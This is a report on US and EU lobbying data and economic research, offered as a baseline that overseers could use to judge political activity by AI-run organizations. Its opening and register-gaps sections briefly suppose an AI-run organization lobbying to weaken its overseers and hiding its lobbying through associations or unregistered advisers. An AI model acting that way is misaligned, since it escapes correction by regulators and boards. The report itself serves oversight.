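# Ordinary levels and returns of corporate lobbying as a baseline for judging AI-run organizations

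## What is corporate lobbying, and why would anyone need a baseline for it?

Corporate lobbying is a company's communication with public officials to influence public policy. A company may send its own employees or hire an outside firm. The officials may be legislators, their staff, or people in the agencies that write and enforce rules. Large companies lobby year after year, often over specific matters such as a tariff, a tax exemption or the wording of a safety rule. American lobbyists defend the practice as an exercise of the First Amendment right to petition the government.

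In an AI-run organization, AI systems rather than people make most operating decisions. Such an organization would still answer to overseers, meaning the regulators, legislators, auditors or board members with authority over it. If it gained influence over them, it might escape correction when something went wrong, so its political activity is worth watching. But ordinary companies routinely lobby their own regulators, so an observer learns very little from seeing an AI-run organization do the same without knowing what a comparable company would have done.

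### What counts as lobbying

*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) defines lobbying as interest groups privately passing information to politicians and the people who work for them. The information can be a statistic, a forecast, a threat or a promise. The group spends money on salaries, research and fees, but none of it goes to the politician.

US law covers a broader list of officials. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a federal law passed in 1995 and amended in 2007, requires lobbyists and their employers to report clients, issues and amounts. It defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, a regulation, the running of a federal program or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Running a program includes awarding contracts and granting permits, so a company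 that presses a senior agency official for a license is lobbying, as is one that presses a senator over a tax bill. "Lobbying activities" also include planning for contacts and doing research to use in them. Speeches, articles, testimony at hearings and written comments in a public rulemaking do not count as contacts, because they are public.

The two definitions agree that lobbying is communicating with officials, directly or through hired agents, to affect public policy. This excludes several other ways of spending money on politics.

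Campaign contributions go to candidates, often through a political action committee (PAC), a fund set up by a company or group. They attract more public attention than lobbying but involve less money. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) puts yearly PAC donations to candidates at $200 million to $250 million, against $3 billion to $3.5 billion for federal lobbying. Super PACs, which emerged after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, can take unlimited sums from companies and spend on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. In 2010, 83 super PACs spent $60 million; in the 2018 election cycle, close to 2,400 spent just over $800 million. Some nonprofit "social welfare" groups also spend on politics and need not name their donors. Their recorded spending peaked at almost $320 million in 2012, according to the same review.

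Bribery is the crime of paying an official in return for an official act. Public campaigns try to influence officials through voters, for example by advertising or by asking employees and customers to write to their representatives. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) excludes this "grass-roots" work from the Act's definition of lobbying activities.

### One bill, from draft to invoice

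Most lobbying leaves little record. A 2013 case is better documented because reporters from *The New York Times* and *Mother Jones* obtained a draft that a bank's lobbyists had given to lawmakers.

Citigroup lobbied to weaken Section 716 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that Congress passed in 2010. This section, known as the "push-out rule", required banks with access to federal deposit insurance or cheap Federal Reserve lending to move their derivatives business into separate companies that could not receive federal help. MapLight's *House to Vote on Derivatives Bill That Was Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* explained before the vote that a House bill, H.R. 992, would severely limit the rule's reach.

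A lobbying effort like this starts when someone at the company notices a bill, or an opening for one. Watching alone does not require anyone to register. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a lobbying firm hired only to monitor an issue has 45 days to register once it makes lobbying contacts or expects to.

The company can then give the work to in-house lobbyists, who are its own employees, or to outside lobbyists, who work for a firm it hires. De Figueiredo and Richter cite evidence that companies avoid outside lobbyists when trade secrets are at risk. Citigroup used at least two outside firms in this period, Rich Feuer Anderson and Capitol Hill Strategies.

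Lobbyists then meet with legislators, concentrating on those who control the agenda, such as committee chairs and bill sponsors. Within this group, they approach allies and undecided legislators and, according to research on targeting, leave firm opponents alone.

Lobbyists often bring legislators finished work. In the Citigroup case, 70 of the 85 lines in the final House bill reflected the bank's recommendations, according to NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013). Two paragraphs matched the bank's draft except for two words that lawmakers had made plural. Lee Drutman of the Sunlight Foundation, a watchdog group, had worked on banking policy around the Capitol in 2009 and 2010, and he described congressional staff as stretched extremely thin. He said lobbyists draft the text, write the talking points and help round up co-sponsors. This fits a theory that Hall and Deardorff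 proposed in 2006, in which lobbying is mainly a subsidy of labor and information to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. On that account, the bank helped sympathetic members do what they already wanted, without changing anyone's mind.

People disagree about how bad this is. Representative Daniel Kildee voted for the bill in committee, learned later who had drafted it, and voted against it on the floor, where it passed on October 30, 2013. He told NHPR that members might have looked more closely had they known. Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, answered that the source of a text does not matter, because many people vet the wording and the member who proposes it has to defend it.

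The last step is reporting the cost. Lobbying filings republished by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, show that Rich Feuer Anderson earned $60,000 from Citigroup in the fourth quarter of 2013. The firm's filings for the bank list H.R. 992 among several bills on Dodd-Frank. A year later, the bank was still paying for work on the bill. Another ProPublica record shows that Capitol Hill Strategies reported $50,000 for the fourth quarter of 2014, but that sum also covers work on a budget resolution and tax reform, with no breakdown. The two fees leave out what the bank spent on its own staff. The filings also do not include the draft text, which the public saw only because someone leaked it.

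Separate records show campaign money in the same case. MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) compared the 70 House Democrats who voted for the bill with the 119 who voted against it. Those in favor had received on average 2.5 times more money from banks during 2011 and 2012. The comparison cannot show whether donations changed votes or banks gave to members who were already friendly to them.

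### Who takes part

Bombardini and Trebbi simplify lobbying to a firm, an official and, in many cases, a lobbyist between them. About 37,000 people worked as federal lobbyists at some point between 1999 and 2008. Over those years the in-house share of lobbying fell from nearly 60 percent to under 40 percent, as companies turned to outside lobbying firms.

Trade associations also lobby on behalf of whole industries, and they have some of the largest budgets. The US Chamber of Commerce spent almost $94 million in 2018, while the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield, among the largest corporate spenders, spent $24 million. But associations account for less than a quarter of lobbying spending in one estimate that Bombardini and Trebbi report, and individual firms are the more common source. Small companies mostly rely on associations because they cannot cover the fixed costs of their own lobbying operation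 or would seldom need one.

Businesses supply most of the money spent on lobbying. De Figueiredo (2004) found that corporations and trade associations accounted for over 84 percent of interest groups' spending on federal lobbying. The later journal version, *Budgets and the timing, intensity, and composition of interest group lobbying* (de Figueiredo, 2024), repeats the 84 percent figure and reports that unions account for 6 percent and membership and ideological groups for 2 percent. It also reports that business makes up 67 percent of PAC giving and, on average, 86 percent of lobbying spending in the nine states with detailed records. The federal figure is more than twenty years old, so it is better read as "a large majority" than as a current measurement.

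Business is less dominant when lobbying is measured by number of organizations rather than by spending. De Figueiredo and Richter cite a survey of 98 randomly chosen issues before Congress between 1999 and 2001, in which business and professional groups, together with coalitions formed for particular issues, made up 54 percent of the groups lobbying. So the typical business lobby spends more than the typical citizens' group or union.

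### What a baseline is for

Citigroup was lobbying over a rule meant to restrain it. Companies lobby most when they have a lot at stake, and a regulated company has the most at stake in what its regulator does. An AI-run bank that lobbied the way Citigroup did would be doing what banks ordinarily do.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 large firms in an industry lobby their regulator, and that an AI-run organization bent on weakening its regulator would certainly lobby too. If an observer initially puts the chance that a particular organization is of this dangerous kind at 1 in 100, seeing it lobby should raise the estimate only to about 1.05 in 100. Now suppose the observer instead sees conduct found in only 2 in 100 ordinary firms but in half of the dangerous organizations. The estimate should then rise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5. The increase is larger mainly because the conduct is rare among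 ordinary firms, and an observer can only know how rare it is by studying them.

A baseline is the range of political activity one would expect of a firm with given characteristics at a given time. An anomaly is activity above or below that range. It is a reason to look further, but it does not establish a motive. A false alarm is a flag on a firm whose conduct is ordinary. In the second invented case, about four flags in five would be false alarms, even though the sign was fairly good, because dangerous organizations were rare.

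A useful baseline must specify which activities it covers. One built from LDA reports would have captured the fees in the Citigroup case but missed the campaign contributions. An organization that moved its budget from private meetings to advertising would appear, on that baseline, to have stopped trying to influence policy. Including more channels helps, but some, such as gifts to groups that keep their donors secret, leave no public record.

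The baseline also depends on which companies are used as peers. Only about one publicly traded company in ten lobbies in its own name, and those that do are much larger than the rest. A registered lobbyist is therefore normal at a big bank but unusual at a small manufacturer. Trade associations complicate the comparison. Under the U.S. Code, the client of an association's lobbyist is the association, not its members, and members generally do not have to report their dues as lobbying. Two firms that spend the same amount on politics can therefore look quite different if one pays an association and the other hires its own lobbyists.

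The baseline also depends on the year, because lobbying follows the legislative calendar. De Figueiredo studied 37 US states, some of which pass a budget only every second year. Total lobbying spending was 43 percent higher in budget years, or 25 percent higher in a more conservative test based on year-to-year changes. Groups mainly concerned with regulation also spent more in those years. His explanation is that a budget has to pass, so it is an easy way to enact unrelated provisions. An overseer who compared a firm's budget-year spending with an average for quiet years could easily flag many firms for a normal increase. Congress budgets every year, so federal data would not show the same cycle, though they might show other surges.

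Finally, a baseline needs a measure, which is usually dollars spent, either as a total or divided by the firm's sales to give lobbying intensity. Measuring what the firm got would be more informative but is much harder. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that firms often lobby to stop a proposal, and when they succeed the law stays the same, so outsiders see no change. Even when a text does change, the length of the change is a poor guide to its value. Allard told NHPR that a lobbyist sometimes wants two words, or the insertion of a "not". Two firms that spend the same amount therefore look the same in spending data, even if one won a great deal with a single word and the other won nothing.

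## What do the US and EU lobbying registers record, and what do they miss?

Most figures on US federal lobbying come from one form, the LD-2, which registered lobbyists and their employers file every quarter under the LDA. The Senate publishes the forms in a searchable database, so anyone can add up what a company reported, but people can still reach quite different totals from the same data, as they did in October 2026 for three AI companies. The European Union's register has vaguer spending figures but better records of who met whom.

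### Who has to file

A person counts as a lobbyist under the LDA if, over three months, they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20 percent of their time working for that client on lobbying activities. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest yearly audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), also gives the current money thresholds. A lobbying firm must register for a client if it receives or expects more than $3,500 from that client for lobbying in a quarter. An organization with its own lobbyists is exempt if it expects to spend no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

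The 20 percent threshold is a share of the time a person spends working for one client. Suppose a former senator works 100 hours for a company in a quarter and spends 15 of them calling officials and preparing for the calls. At 15 percent, she need not register, however many officials she calls. If she had worked only 50 hours in total, the same 15 hours would be 30 percent and she would count as a lobbyist. So a company can keep a well-connected adviser off the register by giving her enough other work. The test also measures an individual's time, so it is unclear how it would apply to contacts made by an AI system.

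### Reading a quarterly report

A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, while a company with in-house lobbyists files a single report for itself.

Lobbying firms report income from the client and companies report their lobbying expenses, both rounded to the nearest $10,000. The Sunlight Foundation's *Lobbying Methodology* describes older data as rounded to the nearest $20,000, with anything under $10,000 allowed to appear as zero, so a zero in those data can mean a small budget.

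Filers choose codes for broad issue areas, such as agriculture or education, and describe the specific matters they worked on, often by naming bills. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Anthropic's report for July to September 2026 included AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, and a bill that would make data center developers pay their sites' electricity costs.

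Listing a bill in these entries does not show whether a company supports or opposes its provisions, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. A company that wants a stricter safety rule and one that wants to block it can file identical reports. This seriously limits the entries' use for monitoring an AI-run organization, whose position on a rule may matter more than the amount it spends.

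The report also doesn't break the amount down by issue. Most reports list several issues, so nobody can calculate an accurate dollar figure for any one of them, according to Auble, a researcher at OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying and campaign finance records (*Income vs Expenses*, a reply to users of lobbying data). Published claims about spending "on AI" or "on tax" usually add up the full lobbying budgets of everyone who mentioned the subject, or count lobbyists instead of dollars.

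Filings name individual lobbyists. The first filing to list a lobbyist for a client must also disclose any senior government or congressional staff job that the person held in the previous 20 years. Researchers use these disclosures to study how people move between government and lobbying.

Finally, the report lists which chambers of Congress and federal agencies the lobbyists contacted. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic disclosed contacts with both chambers, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The form does not require lobbyists to disclose which legislators or officials they spoke to, or how often. A company that met one senator once would therefore make the same entry, "Senate", as a company that visited forty Senate offices.

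Since lobbying contacts aren't counted, researchers mostly use spending to estimate activity. Thieme (2023) tested this with records from Wisconsin, where organizations report both the hours their lobbyists work and the payments they receive. Changes in spending generally followed changes in hours, so spending is a reasonable proxy. The link was weaker for outside lobbyists than for in-house ones, perhaps because a lobbyist on a fixed monthly fee earns the same however many hours they work.

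### Two definitions of lobbying expenses

A company reporting its own lobbying expenses can either apply the LDA's definition of lobbying or report the figure it already calculates for tax purposes under section 162(e) of the Internal Revenue Code, which stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs. Nonprofits have a similar option under a different section. The form shows which method the filer used.

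The tax definition includes lobbying of state legislatures and grass-roots campaigns aimed at the public, both of which the LDA definition excludes. But it covers fewer executive officials, so it can miss the cost of lobbying an agency's second-tier leadership over a rule or a contract. A company with large state campaigns will therefore tend to report more under the tax method, and one that mainly lobbies federal agencies may report less. If a company switches methods from one year to the next, its reported spending can change even if its lobbying doesn't.

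The form alone does not contain enough information to convert one figure reliably into the other. The practical solution is to record each company's method and, where the sample is large enough, compare only companies that used the same method.

### Why two totals for the same quarter differed by $1.7 million

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported lobbying expenses of $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae (2026). These add up to $5.79 million. But *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, nearly 30 percent more.

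Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia used the tax definition and the other two companies used the LDA's. The different definitions make Nvidia's amount hard to compare with the others, but they cannot explain the gap. Each company reports one amount for the quarter under one method, and the three amounts add up to $5.79 million however each company calculated its own.

The more likely cause is double counting. A company that files its own report must include what it paid outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income. If a company spends $1 million on its own staff and $500,000 on outside firms, its report should show $1.5 million. Someone who then adds the outside firms' reports gets $2 million. Auble warns against this error and advises using only the records that OpenSecrets has marked to prevent it.

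The previous quarter's figures fit this explanation. POGO found that spending had risen 23 percent since then, which implies a total of about $6.1 million for April to June. The companies' own reports for those months add up to only $4.42 million, based on the figures in *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The gap was again about $1.7 million, and fees to outside firms on regular contracts would produce such a steady gap.

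Nvidia's totals suggest the same thing. Infobae reports that Nvidia spent $6.04 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia reported $1.25 million for the second quarter, and UA.News says the third quarter was its first above $2 million, so Nvidia's own reports for the nine months can total at most about $5.4 million. The 2025 figures show a similar mismatch, with $6 million in Infobae and $4.9 million in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

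This is still an inference from totals. Adding up the outside firms' reports for the three companies would test it directly. Another useful check would be whether any of the companies made the opposite mistake and left outside fees out of its own report. Roll Call's *Common Filing Errors Obscure Lobby Reports* (2010) described a study that found about 1,200 organizations that might have done this, omitting at least $338 million over 12 years. If the AI companies did the same, $7.5 million would be the better total. Without evidence that they did, $5.8 million is the figure to use because it follows the filing rules.

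Double counting also makes growth look smaller, because it adds a roughly constant sum to both quarters. The spending in the companies' own reports rose by about 31 percent between the two quarters, compared with POGO's figure of 23 percent.

Totals can also change as more filings appear. Issue One (2026), an advocacy group that tracks technology lobbying, added $740,000 to a published total after a filing from TikTok's US business appeared on the Senate website. A baseline for the latest quarter is best calculated after late filings and amendments have come in.

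### How accurate are the reports that do get filed?

For its latest audit, GAO randomly sampled 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports filed for the year to June 2025. It excluded reports with no activity or with less than $5,000 in income or expenses. Auditors interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents supporting the reports.

GAO estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports, and that only about 2 percent of those reports were off by $10,000 or more. Its estimate of the documented share a year earlier was 93 percent. Documentation was weaker for other fields. An estimated 87 percent of reports had documents for all their issue codes, and 80 percent had documents for every lobbyist named. Among reports that listed agencies, 81 percent had documents for every agency. Most of these estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points,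 and the one for agencies has a margin of up to 14.

The field on past government jobs was the least reliable, and about 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose one properly. GAO also checked 160 of the separate reports on political contributions that lobbyists file twice a year, and estimates that 7 percent of all such reports left out at least one contribution. The dollar amounts are therefore a more reliable baseline than the data on political connections.

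However, the audit only tests whether a lobbyist has paperwork that matches the report. GAO did not look for people who should have registered but did not, or check whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place, and the law does not require it to do either. A great deal of lobbying could therefore go unreported despite the 94 percent score.

Enforcement recovers little of what the register misses, because it mainly deals with registered lobbyists who fail to file reports. Congressional officials referred 12,391 such cases to the US Attorney's Office in Washington for the filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had resolved about 46 percent of them by filing the missing reports. Violations can bring civil penalties of up to $200,000 each and, in criminal cases, up to five years in prison. The office did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal actions against lobbyists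 under the Act in 2025.

### What stays outside the federal register

Lobbying by unregistered advisers is the hardest gap to measure, because their names appear in no filing. Some are breaking the law, but others, like the former senator with 15 hours of lobbying, are not. If their employer also has registered lobbyists, its reported total should still include the cost of the advisers' lobbying. If nobody working for the company meets the definition of a lobbyist, the company files nothing and looks the same in the register as one that does not lobby.

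State lobbying is easier to find but tedious to collect, because each state has its own register and definitions. Wisconsin, for example, records hours spent lobbying, which the federal register does not. A company fighting an AI bill in a state capital could spend heavily without changing its federal figure, unless it uses the tax method. Comparing two companies' lobbying on state regulation would therefore require the records of the states involved.

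The register also does not attribute association dues to the firms that pay them. This could hide a lot of AI lobbying. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any other organization, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.

A filing must name a member as an "affiliated organization" if the member contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively helps plan, supervise or control the lobbying. Paying dues alone is not enough. In GAO's sample, four lobbyists said they worked with affiliated organizations, and one of the four had not disclosed it. GAO had to rely on their answers because there is no outside record to check them against.

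### The EU Transparency Register

The European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission run the EU register together under a 2021 agreement. The agreement binds the institutions but does not impose a general legal duty on lobbyists. Instead, the institutions require registration for certain kinds of access, such as meeting a European commissioner or getting a long-term pass to the Parliament's buildings. A company that does not need such access can lobby unregistered, although this would be awkward for a large company with much at stake in Brussels.

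Registrants in the EU register describe their interests, list the EU laws and policies they try to influence, and state how many people work on them. Companies also report their estimated annual lobbying costs as a band. A company whose costs rise from €100,000 to €199,999 stays in the same band, but one more euro moves it to the next. For the largest spenders, the bands are €1 million wide, up to a top band of €10 million or more. Consultancies also report a band for what each client pays them. Organizations that say they represent no commercial interests give their overall budget and main sources of funding instead of lobbying costs.

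Registrants declare all of this themselves. A small secretariat staffed by the three institutions reviews entries, asks for corrections and looks into complaints. It can remove a registrant, which then loses its access, but it cannot impose fines.

In April 2024, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU's lobbying register gave useful but limited information. The requirement to register before a meeting covered only prearranged meetings with the most senior staff. Lobbyists could therefore meet lower-ranking officials without registering, and chance encounters, phone calls and emails were not covered. The auditors found the checks on data quality insufficient. They also warned that some organizations could avoid naming their funders by declaring that they represented their own interests or those of their members.

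The Commission partly closed the first gap in January 2025. It extended its rules on meeting only registered lobbyists and publishing those meetings beyond directors-general, the heads of its departments, to all staff in management posts. Any rise in published meetings from 2025 onward will partly reflect this change, so a baseline should treat the years before and after it separately.

These published meetings show which official met which organization, when, and on what subject. The American system has no such records, so the EU's are better for counting contacts, even though they miss calls and emails. American spending data are far more precise and come out four times a year. Combining the two into one measure of political activity would be a mistake, because the yearly cost bands reported in Brussels and the quarterly sums reported in Washington cover different work.

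### Which way the gaps push a baseline

Gaps in the registers distort comparisons between companies mainly when they affect some companies more than others. An AI-run organization that did all its lobbying through registered staff and reported every dollar could look unusually active next to peers that relied on associations and unregistered advisers. More worryingly, an AI-run organization trying to escape notice could use those same channels to look less active than it is. The table gives the likely direction of each bias.

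| Gap | What goes wrong | Effect on a baseline of ordinary firms |
|---|---|---|
| Adding outside firms' reports to a company's own | The same fees count twice | Too high |
| Companies omitting outside fees from their own reports | Part of the budget is missing | Too low |
| Tax-code accounting | Amounts include state and grass-roots lobbying but leave out some agency contacts | Too high or too low, depending on the firm |
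| Registration thresholds | Small efforts produce no report | Too low, mostly for small firms |
| Unregistered advisers | Names, and sometimes all spending, are missing | Too low |
| State lobbying | Federal reports under the LDA definition exclude it | Too low |
| Association dues | Spending appears under the association's name | Too low for firms that rely on associations |
| Late filings and amendments | Recent totals are incomplete | Usually too low at first |
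| EU spending bands | Exact amounts and small changes disappear | Either way |
| EU self-declared costs with limited checks | Errors can go unnoticed | Unknown |
| EU contacts outside the meeting rules | Calls, emails and some meetings go unrecorded | Too low for contacts |

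## How many firms lobby, how much do they spend, and how does that depend on size?

Companies, unions, associations and other groups spent between $5 billion and $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025. The higher figure comes from Bloomberg Government (2026). OpenSecrets' total passed $5 billion for the first time, according to The Hilltop (2026), Howard University's student newspaper. That was about 14 percent more than OpenSecrets' 2024 total of $4.4 billion (Washington Examiner, *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024*, 2025).

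Bloomberg Government announced its total without saying how it handles double counting, which the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* gives as the reason exact totals are hard to produce. Double counting probably explains at most part of the gap between the two national totals, since it seems to have inflated the three AI companies' total by nearly 30 percent, while the national totals differ by at most 6 percent. A smaller disagreement, for example over late amendments, would be enough to produce a gap of that size.

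The 2025 record also looks less dramatic once adjusted for inflation. The Washington Examiner puts the earlier inflation-adjusted peak in 2009 and argues that 2025 equaled or exceeded it. A baseline that covers many years therefore needs constant dollars, so that inflation isn't mistaken for growing political activity.

### How many listed companies lobby

Researchers count the companies that lobby by matching client names in lobbying filings to a list of companies. They mostly use publicly traded companies, which publish their sales and staff numbers.

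Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 listed US companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent lobbied at any point in that period. On average, those that lobbied had about four times the sales and three and a half times the employees of those that did not.

*The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation* (Huneeus and Kim, 2018) found that 766 of 7,646 listed companies, or 10 percent, lobbied in 2017. Kerr and colleagues also found 10 percent, but over nine years, so the single-year figure implies more lobbying. The average from 1999 onward was 11.8 percent a year. Some of the difference between the studies may come from matching company names, which is laborious because software does not easily recognize that "IBM" and "International Business Machines Corporation" are the same client.

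Participation was much higher among the 1,711 companies in *Power Law Lobbying* (Lincoln 2020). In a typical year 23.6 percent of them lobbied, and 45.4 percent lobbied at least once between 1998 and 2015. (Lincoln writes that 935 companies lobbied at some point, but his table gives 776, and 935 is the number that never lobbied.) He included only companies that stayed on the stock market for all 18 years, and their sales averaged $4.5 billion a year.

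The "one in ten" figure describes listed companies in general. Among large companies that have been listed for decades, close to half have lobbied at some point. None of the three counts covers private companies, and an AI-run organization might well be private. Kerr and colleagues expect a typical private firm to be less likely to lobby because it is smaller.

The 2017 count is also nine years old. Total spending on federal lobbying was then no more than about $3.5 billion a year, and it has since grown by over 40 percent before adjusting for inflation. The growth may mean that more companies lobby now or that the same ones spend more.

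A company that lobbies on a bill is often one of only a few doing so. Huneeus and Kim counted the clients that reported lobbying on each bill over ten Congresses, and the median was two. Bose, the audio company, was the only firm to report lobbying on a Senate bill that would have cut the import duty on certain noise-reducing headphones. An AI-run organization that is the only one lobbying on an obscure bill is therefore doing something quite common.

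### Why the same companies lobby every year

Kerr and colleagues found that 92 percent of companies that lobbied in one year did so again the next. In a typical year, 96 percent of lobbying spending came from companies that had lobbied the year before. Huneeus and Kim found a somewhat smaller share of companies continuing, with more than 80 percent of those that lobbied in 2016 doing so again in 2017.

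This is a little surprising. Bills come and go, so one might expect companies to hire lobbyists when a bill threatens them and drop them afterwards. Kerr and colleagues explain the persistence by the cost of starting. A company new to lobbying has to find suitable lobbyists, teach them its business, decide what to ask for, and work out who its allies and opponents are. It pays most of this cost once. In a simplified version of their model, a company lobbies this year if

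π + V ≥ F, when it did not lobby last year,

π + V ≥ 0, when it did.

Here π is the extra profit the company expects from lobbying this year, after paying for it. F is the cost of starting to lobby. V is the value today of being able to lobby next year without paying F again.

Suppose F is $200,000, V is $80,000, and lobbying would bring in $50,000 this year. A company that has never lobbied stays out, because the $50,000 and the $80,000 add up to $130,000, which is less than the $200,000 cost of starting. A company that already lobbies continues, and would do so even if it expected to lose $30,000 this year, because keeping its lobbyists is worth $80,000 to it. Two otherwise identical companies can therefore behave differently for years because one of them once had a reason to start.

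In the model, lobbying can also become more profitable with experience, as a company gets to know officials and learns the rules. This would likewise keep companies lobbying once they have started.

A simpler explanation is that some companies always have a lot at stake in Washington and others never do. A defense contractor might lobby every year even if starting were free. Kerr and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by controlling for sales, employees, research spending, industry imports and lasting differences between companies. Having lobbied last year raised the chance of lobbying this year by 65 percentage points in one set of estimates and by 44 points in another, although the method behind the lower estimate tends to understate persistence when the data cover only a few years.

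The raw gap between companies that already lobbied and those that did not is larger. Only about 330 of the 3,260 companies ever lobbied, so only around 1 percent of the rest can have started in a typical year, compared with the 92 percent of companies already lobbying that continued. Past lobbying would then account for between half and three quarters of the gap, and differences between the companies for the rest. The companies' response to a cut in skilled-worker visas in 2004 also supports a barrier to entry. But the estimates combine the cost of starting with the benefits of experience, so the cost in dollars can't be worked out from them.

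Small companies' reliance on associations is also consistent with there being a cost to start lobbying. The US Chamber of Commerce advertises that 96 percent of its members have 100 employees or fewer.

A company's lobbying last year is a good guide to whether it will lobby this year and how much it will spend. Huneeus and Kim compared companies' spending in consecutive years and found that a company that spent twice as much as another in one year spent, on average, about 1.9 times as much the next.

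A new organization has no such history, but Kerr and colleagues looked at companies that began lobbying after 1998 and continued until 2006. Their median spending was $74,000 in the first year, then rose to about $200,000 and leveled off. An AI-run organization that nearly tripled its lobbying budget in its early years would be following an ordinary pattern, and other recent starters are a better comparison for it than companies that have had a Washington office for decades.

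Companies change the issues they lobby on much more often than they start or stop lobbying. Among companies that lobbied two years running, 60 percent changed the set of issues they reported. A new issue code in a company's filings is therefore weak evidence of unusual activity.

### Does spending rise in proportion to sales?

Larger companies are more likely to lobby and tend to spend more when they do. In 2015 the 100 largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big US listed companies, spent $490 million on federal lobbying, while the other 400 spent $363 million (Welsh and Young 2017, cited in Lincoln). That is an average of $4.9 million per company in the top group and about $0.9 million in the rest.

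How fast spending rises with size is less clear. Economists usually measure this with an elasticity, here the percentage difference in lobbying spending associated with a 1 percent difference in sales. If the elasticity is 1, a company with ten times the sales spends ten times as much. Bombardini and Trebbi, citing Huneeus and Kim, put it at around 1 for companies that lobby. However, Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 28 percent between sales and lobbying spending.

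These two results could both be true, because an elasticity describes the average slope, while a correlation also depends on how widely companies scatter around it. If companies with $1 billion in sales spend an average of $200,000 on lobbying, and companies with $10 billion spend an average of $2 million, the elasticity is 1. But if some of the $10 billion companies spend $50,000 and others spend $15 million, knowing a company's sales doesn't help much in guessing its lobbying budget. A correlation of 28 percent means that a straight line through the data accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in spending (0.28 squared).

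The elasticity of 1 is doubtful, though, because it seems to come from reading a graph the wrong way round. Huneeus and Kim plot the logarithm of sales against the logarithm of lobbying spending and find a slope of 0.984. So companies that spent 1 percent more on lobbying had about 1 percent higher sales on average. It does not follow that companies with 1 percent higher sales spent 1 percent more on lobbying. The slopes in the two directions are linked by the correlation between the two logarithms, r:

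(slope of sales on spending) × (slope of spending on sales) = r²

The elasticity of spending with respect to sales is therefore r² / 0.984. It is near 1 only if r is near 1, which would leave almost no scatter. If r were 0.5, the elasticity would be about 0.25. Kerr's correlation of 28 percent would give only 0.08, but it may be based on dollar amounts rather than logarithms, so it cannot simply be put into the formula.

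Lincoln estimated how lobbying spending changed as the same company's size changed over time. An extra $1 billion in sales went with about $48,000 more in yearly lobbying, and an extra thousand employees with about $7,700 more. At the average sales and spending in his data, the sales estimate implies an elasticity of roughly 0.2. This figure is less suited to comparing different companies, because a company may be slow to adjust its lobbying as it grows, while long-established large and small companies have had time to settle at different levels. Still, it does not support the idea that spending rises in proportion to sales.

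In Lincoln's data, the average company that lobbied spent roughly 22 cents per $1,000 of sales. Using this ratio, called lobbying intensity, to compare companies of different sizes assumes that spending rises in proportion to sales (an elasticity of 1). If the elasticity were 0.5, a company with 100 times the sales of another would normally spend only 10 times as much, so its intensity would be a tenth as high. An observer who flagged high intensity would then keep flagging small companies and miss large ones whose spending was high for their size.

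Huneeus and Kim argue that lobbying itself makes companies bigger. If they are right, lobbying causes some of the link between size and spending.

### A few companies do most of the spending

Lobbying budgets are extremely uneven. General Electric spent $578 million between 1998 and 2015, more than any other company in Lincoln's sample. More than 100 of the top 150 each spent less than a tenth of that.

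Lincoln describes this pattern with a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values make up much of the total. To estimate it, he ranks companies by their lobbying spending, with the biggest spender ranked first. If s is a company's spending, a power law has the form

rank = A × s^β

where A is a constant and β is the exponent. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln(rank) = a + β ln(s)

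A company's rank is the number of companies that spend at least as much as it does, so β measures how quickly that number falls as spending rises. Lincoln's estimate is −0.36, which means that each doubling of the spending threshold reduces the number of companies above it by about 22 percent. In a normal distribution, the number falls far more quickly at the top, which is why nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while many companies spend ten times the average on lobbying.

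The straight line accounts for 82 percent of the variation in the logarithm of rank (an R² of 0.82). Lincoln also tried adding the square of ln(s), which lets the line bend, and the R² rose to 0.97. Both results were stable from year to year.

The improvement suggests that the simple power law is systematically wrong, predicting too steep a drop in spending among the biggest spenders. With an exponent of −0.36, the third-ranked company should spend only about 5 percent as much as the first. Over the 18 years, third-ranked Verizon spent $375 million, or 65 percent of first-ranked General Electric's total. The comparison is rough because Lincoln estimated the exponent from yearly spending, not 18-year totals, but that can hardly explain such a large miss.

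The bent line falls faster at higher budgets. On Lincoln's estimates, raising the spending threshold from $400,000 to $800,000 excludes about 15 percent of the companies, while raising it from $10 million to $20 million excludes about 34 percent. Budgets are therefore very skewed, but very large ones are rarer than the simple formula implies. An observer who relied on the formula would worry too little about a company with a very large budget.

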